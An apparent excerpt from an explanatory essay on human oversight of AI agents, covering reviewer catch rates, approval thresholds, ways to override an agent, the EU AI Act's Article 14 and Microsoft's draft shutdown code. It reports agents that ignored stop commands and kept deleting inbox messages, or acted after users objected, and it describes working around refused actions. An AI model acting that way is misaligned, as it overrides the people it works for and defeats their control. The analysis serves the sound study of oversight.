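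A second group reviewed only the 10 actions that a model passed on to them, including all 7 unrequested ones. They blocked 53.9 per cent, so cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 did not improve judgement. This suggests that reducing the number of prompts is not enough by itself, although fatigue over a working day could still affect reviewers. The result does not cover automatic blocking, because the model could only allow an action or ask a person.

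A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the requests. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two unrequested actions and no required ones, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". The group felt as much in control as the other groups. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment ended, which makes the comparison slightly weaker.

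Interviews and bug reports show how the problem arises in practice. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. (Some reports had both problems.)

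These studies do not establish how often people catch errors in general. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks. People may also review less closely as prompts accumulate, which *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, treats as a hypothesis still to be tested. Anthropic's results support this hypothesis, but nobody appears to have measured the decline in ordinary work.

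### What a fallible reviewer does to the threshold

The earlier example of a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors and never overturns a correct action extends to any catch rate, h. If p is the agent's probability of being right and an error costs c_w, a review saves h(1 − p)c_w on average. Asking pays when that saving is more than the cost of the review, c_l, so the agent should ask when

p < 1 − c_l/(h·c_w)

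The table applies this formula to several catch rates. The results are illustrative, because a rate measured on dangerous commands in a coding test may not apply to refunds or other work.

| Share of errors caught (h) | Error costs 4 times a review | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 39% | 37% | 97.5% | 99.97% |
| 13.6% | Never ask | 93% | 99.93% |
| 5% | Never ask | 80% | 99.8% |

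A review costs the invented retailer $5. If the agent is 95 per cent sure of a $500 refund decision, the expected loss is $25. A perfect reviewer would save all $25, but one who catches 13.6 per cent of errors would save an average of $3.40, which is less than the review costs. A $20 refund would not be worth reviewing even if the agent were certain to be wrong, because the same reviewer would save an average of $2.72.

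A lower threshold means that this reviewer is not worth the money for the unreviewed actions, even though those actions are no safer. The retailer may need a better reviewer, a hard limit or an automatic check for them. An automatic check that caught 89 per cent of errors and cost 5 cents would be worth running on a $500 refund unless the agent was more than about 99.99 per cent sure, leaving out the cost of any valid refunds the check blocked.

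The catch rate can also depend on how often the agent asks for review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who, with each request, becomes more likely to approve without reading. Its results come from simulated reviewers, but Anthropic's figures show how much the effect could matter. Suppose one rule sends a person 10 actions that include 2 errors, and a stricter rule sends 100 actions that include 4 errors spread evenly. If the person catches 17 per cent of errors in the first 50 requests and 5 per cent after that, they catch an average of 0.34 errors under the first rule and 0.44 under the stricter one, with ten times as many requests to review.

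Each question an agent asks therefore makes the reviewer less likely to answer the next one carefully. A developer who sets the threshold for asking by considering only the effort of a single review will make the agent ask too often.

### Four ways to override an agent

Human override can take the form of approving each action, approving a plan, watching the agent and interrupting it, or answering questions that the agent raises.

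| Form of override | When the person decides | What it suits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Before every risky step | A single dangerous step | An error in a long run of routine requests |
| Approve a plan | Before the work starts | A misunderstood request | A harmful detail that is not in the plan |
| Monitor and interrupt | While the agent works | A run that is going wrong | An action that finishes too quickly |
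| Answer the agent's questions | When the agent is unsure | Missing information | A confident mistake |

**Approving a plan** takes one decision instead of dozens, and a user can judge a plan without understanding every command. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. But a plan to "remove unused files" does not specify which files the agent will delete. Approval limits the agent only if an enforcement point compares its actions with the plan, for example by allowing deletions only in one named folder.

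**Monitoring** becomes more common as people gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, analysed how people used Claude Code before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or has to stop.)

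Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing strategy, from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but interruptions would also rise if experienced users attempted harder tasks, and people unhappy with the agent may have left before reaching 750 sessions. Users mostly interrupted for mundane reasons. In 32 per cent of cases they supplied technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study did not measure how many harmful actions users stopped in time.

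Interrupting fails if the agent is too fast or does not obey. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of reported incidents, includes cases where an agent completed a consequential action before anyone could reasonably react. In 25 of the 42 incidents where intervention failed with a less autonomous agent, the agent carried on or went further after the user objected. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. A stop command should therefore cut off the agent's tools at the enforcement point, rather than rely on the model to read and obey it.

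The agent already asks questions more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while 11 per cent of stops were to get approval or confirmation. These questions draw on information that only the user has, so they are probably a better use of attention than another routine prompt. However, Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask needless questions or ask at the wrong moment.

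Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. The company would benefit commercially if regulators agreed, but its later experiment supports the conclusion for long coding sessions. Yan's results are a reason to keep some approvals, since people who approved each action blocked more unrequested actions than either of the other groups. The difference may be that they had a few clearly described decisions to make.

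### Fewer requests and better evidence

One way to reduce the burden is to ask people to review only irreversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from Anthropic's business customers and other developers, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, so people would receive about 8 requests per 1,000 tool calls. Claude classified the calls, and it could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Some reversible actions are also severe enough to need review.

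The remaining requests should show what an action will do, not just the text of the command. Reviewers could be shown the same kind of report that Caper gives its checking model after a trial run.

A clearer display does not always produce better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) presents an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A company that tested the display only by asking reviewers whether they liked it might wrongly conclude that it made them more accurate.

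Time spent is a more useful sign than confidence of whether a reviewer caught an error. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one. Some of the extra time went to the repair, so forcing everyone to wait five minutes would not close the gap in detection. But a reviewer who approves a complicated refund in two seconds has probably not checked it.

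*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes changing reviewers' jobs as well as the interface they use. Reviewers could rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI to keep the skills needed to judge it. The person who approves an action should not benefit from approving it. For the retailer, that would rule out paying support workers by the number of cases they close. These proposals are sensible but still need testing with agents.

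A company could also test its own reviewers by putting refunds with known errors into the review queue, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and using the share that staff catch as h. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, 0.3 is a much better basis for the retailer's threshold than the assumption that they catch everything. The planted cases have to look like real ones, and software must block the payments if a reviewer approves them.

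Similarly accurate agents may need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. A plausible reason is that the second system was better at identifying its own errors, so reviewers had fewer correct cases to read.

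### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and decide not to use the system. They must also be able to override or reverse its output and stop it in a safe state with a button or similar procedure. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

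Awareness of the risk may not be enough for reviewers to catch errors. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had been told that code could pass the checks and still be wrong, but they missed most of the silent defects. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. A developer could provide a clear warning and a working stop button and still have reviewers who approve nearly everything, although a regulator might reasonably question whether that oversight was effective.

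The article does not yet apply. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether someone qualifies for a loan, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

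Systems of a type already on the market before the relevant date generally do not have to meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly. Many ordinary agents will also fall outside Article 14. An agent that buys shoes or handles refunds would not usually count as high-risk, though one that decides who gets a loan probably would.

### Microsoft's draft code on shutdown

A stop button is more dependable if the model does not resist it. In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own AI models, intended to keep people in meaningful control of AI, even AI far more capable than they are. The code is meant to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

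According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A model trained on the code would have to distinguish workarounds, such as splitting a refused refund into smaller ones, from permitted alternatives, such as paying the refund to a gift card.

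When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training, so there is no evidence of how well models would follow it. Even a model that accepts every shutdown order will keep working if its reviewer approves requests without reading them.
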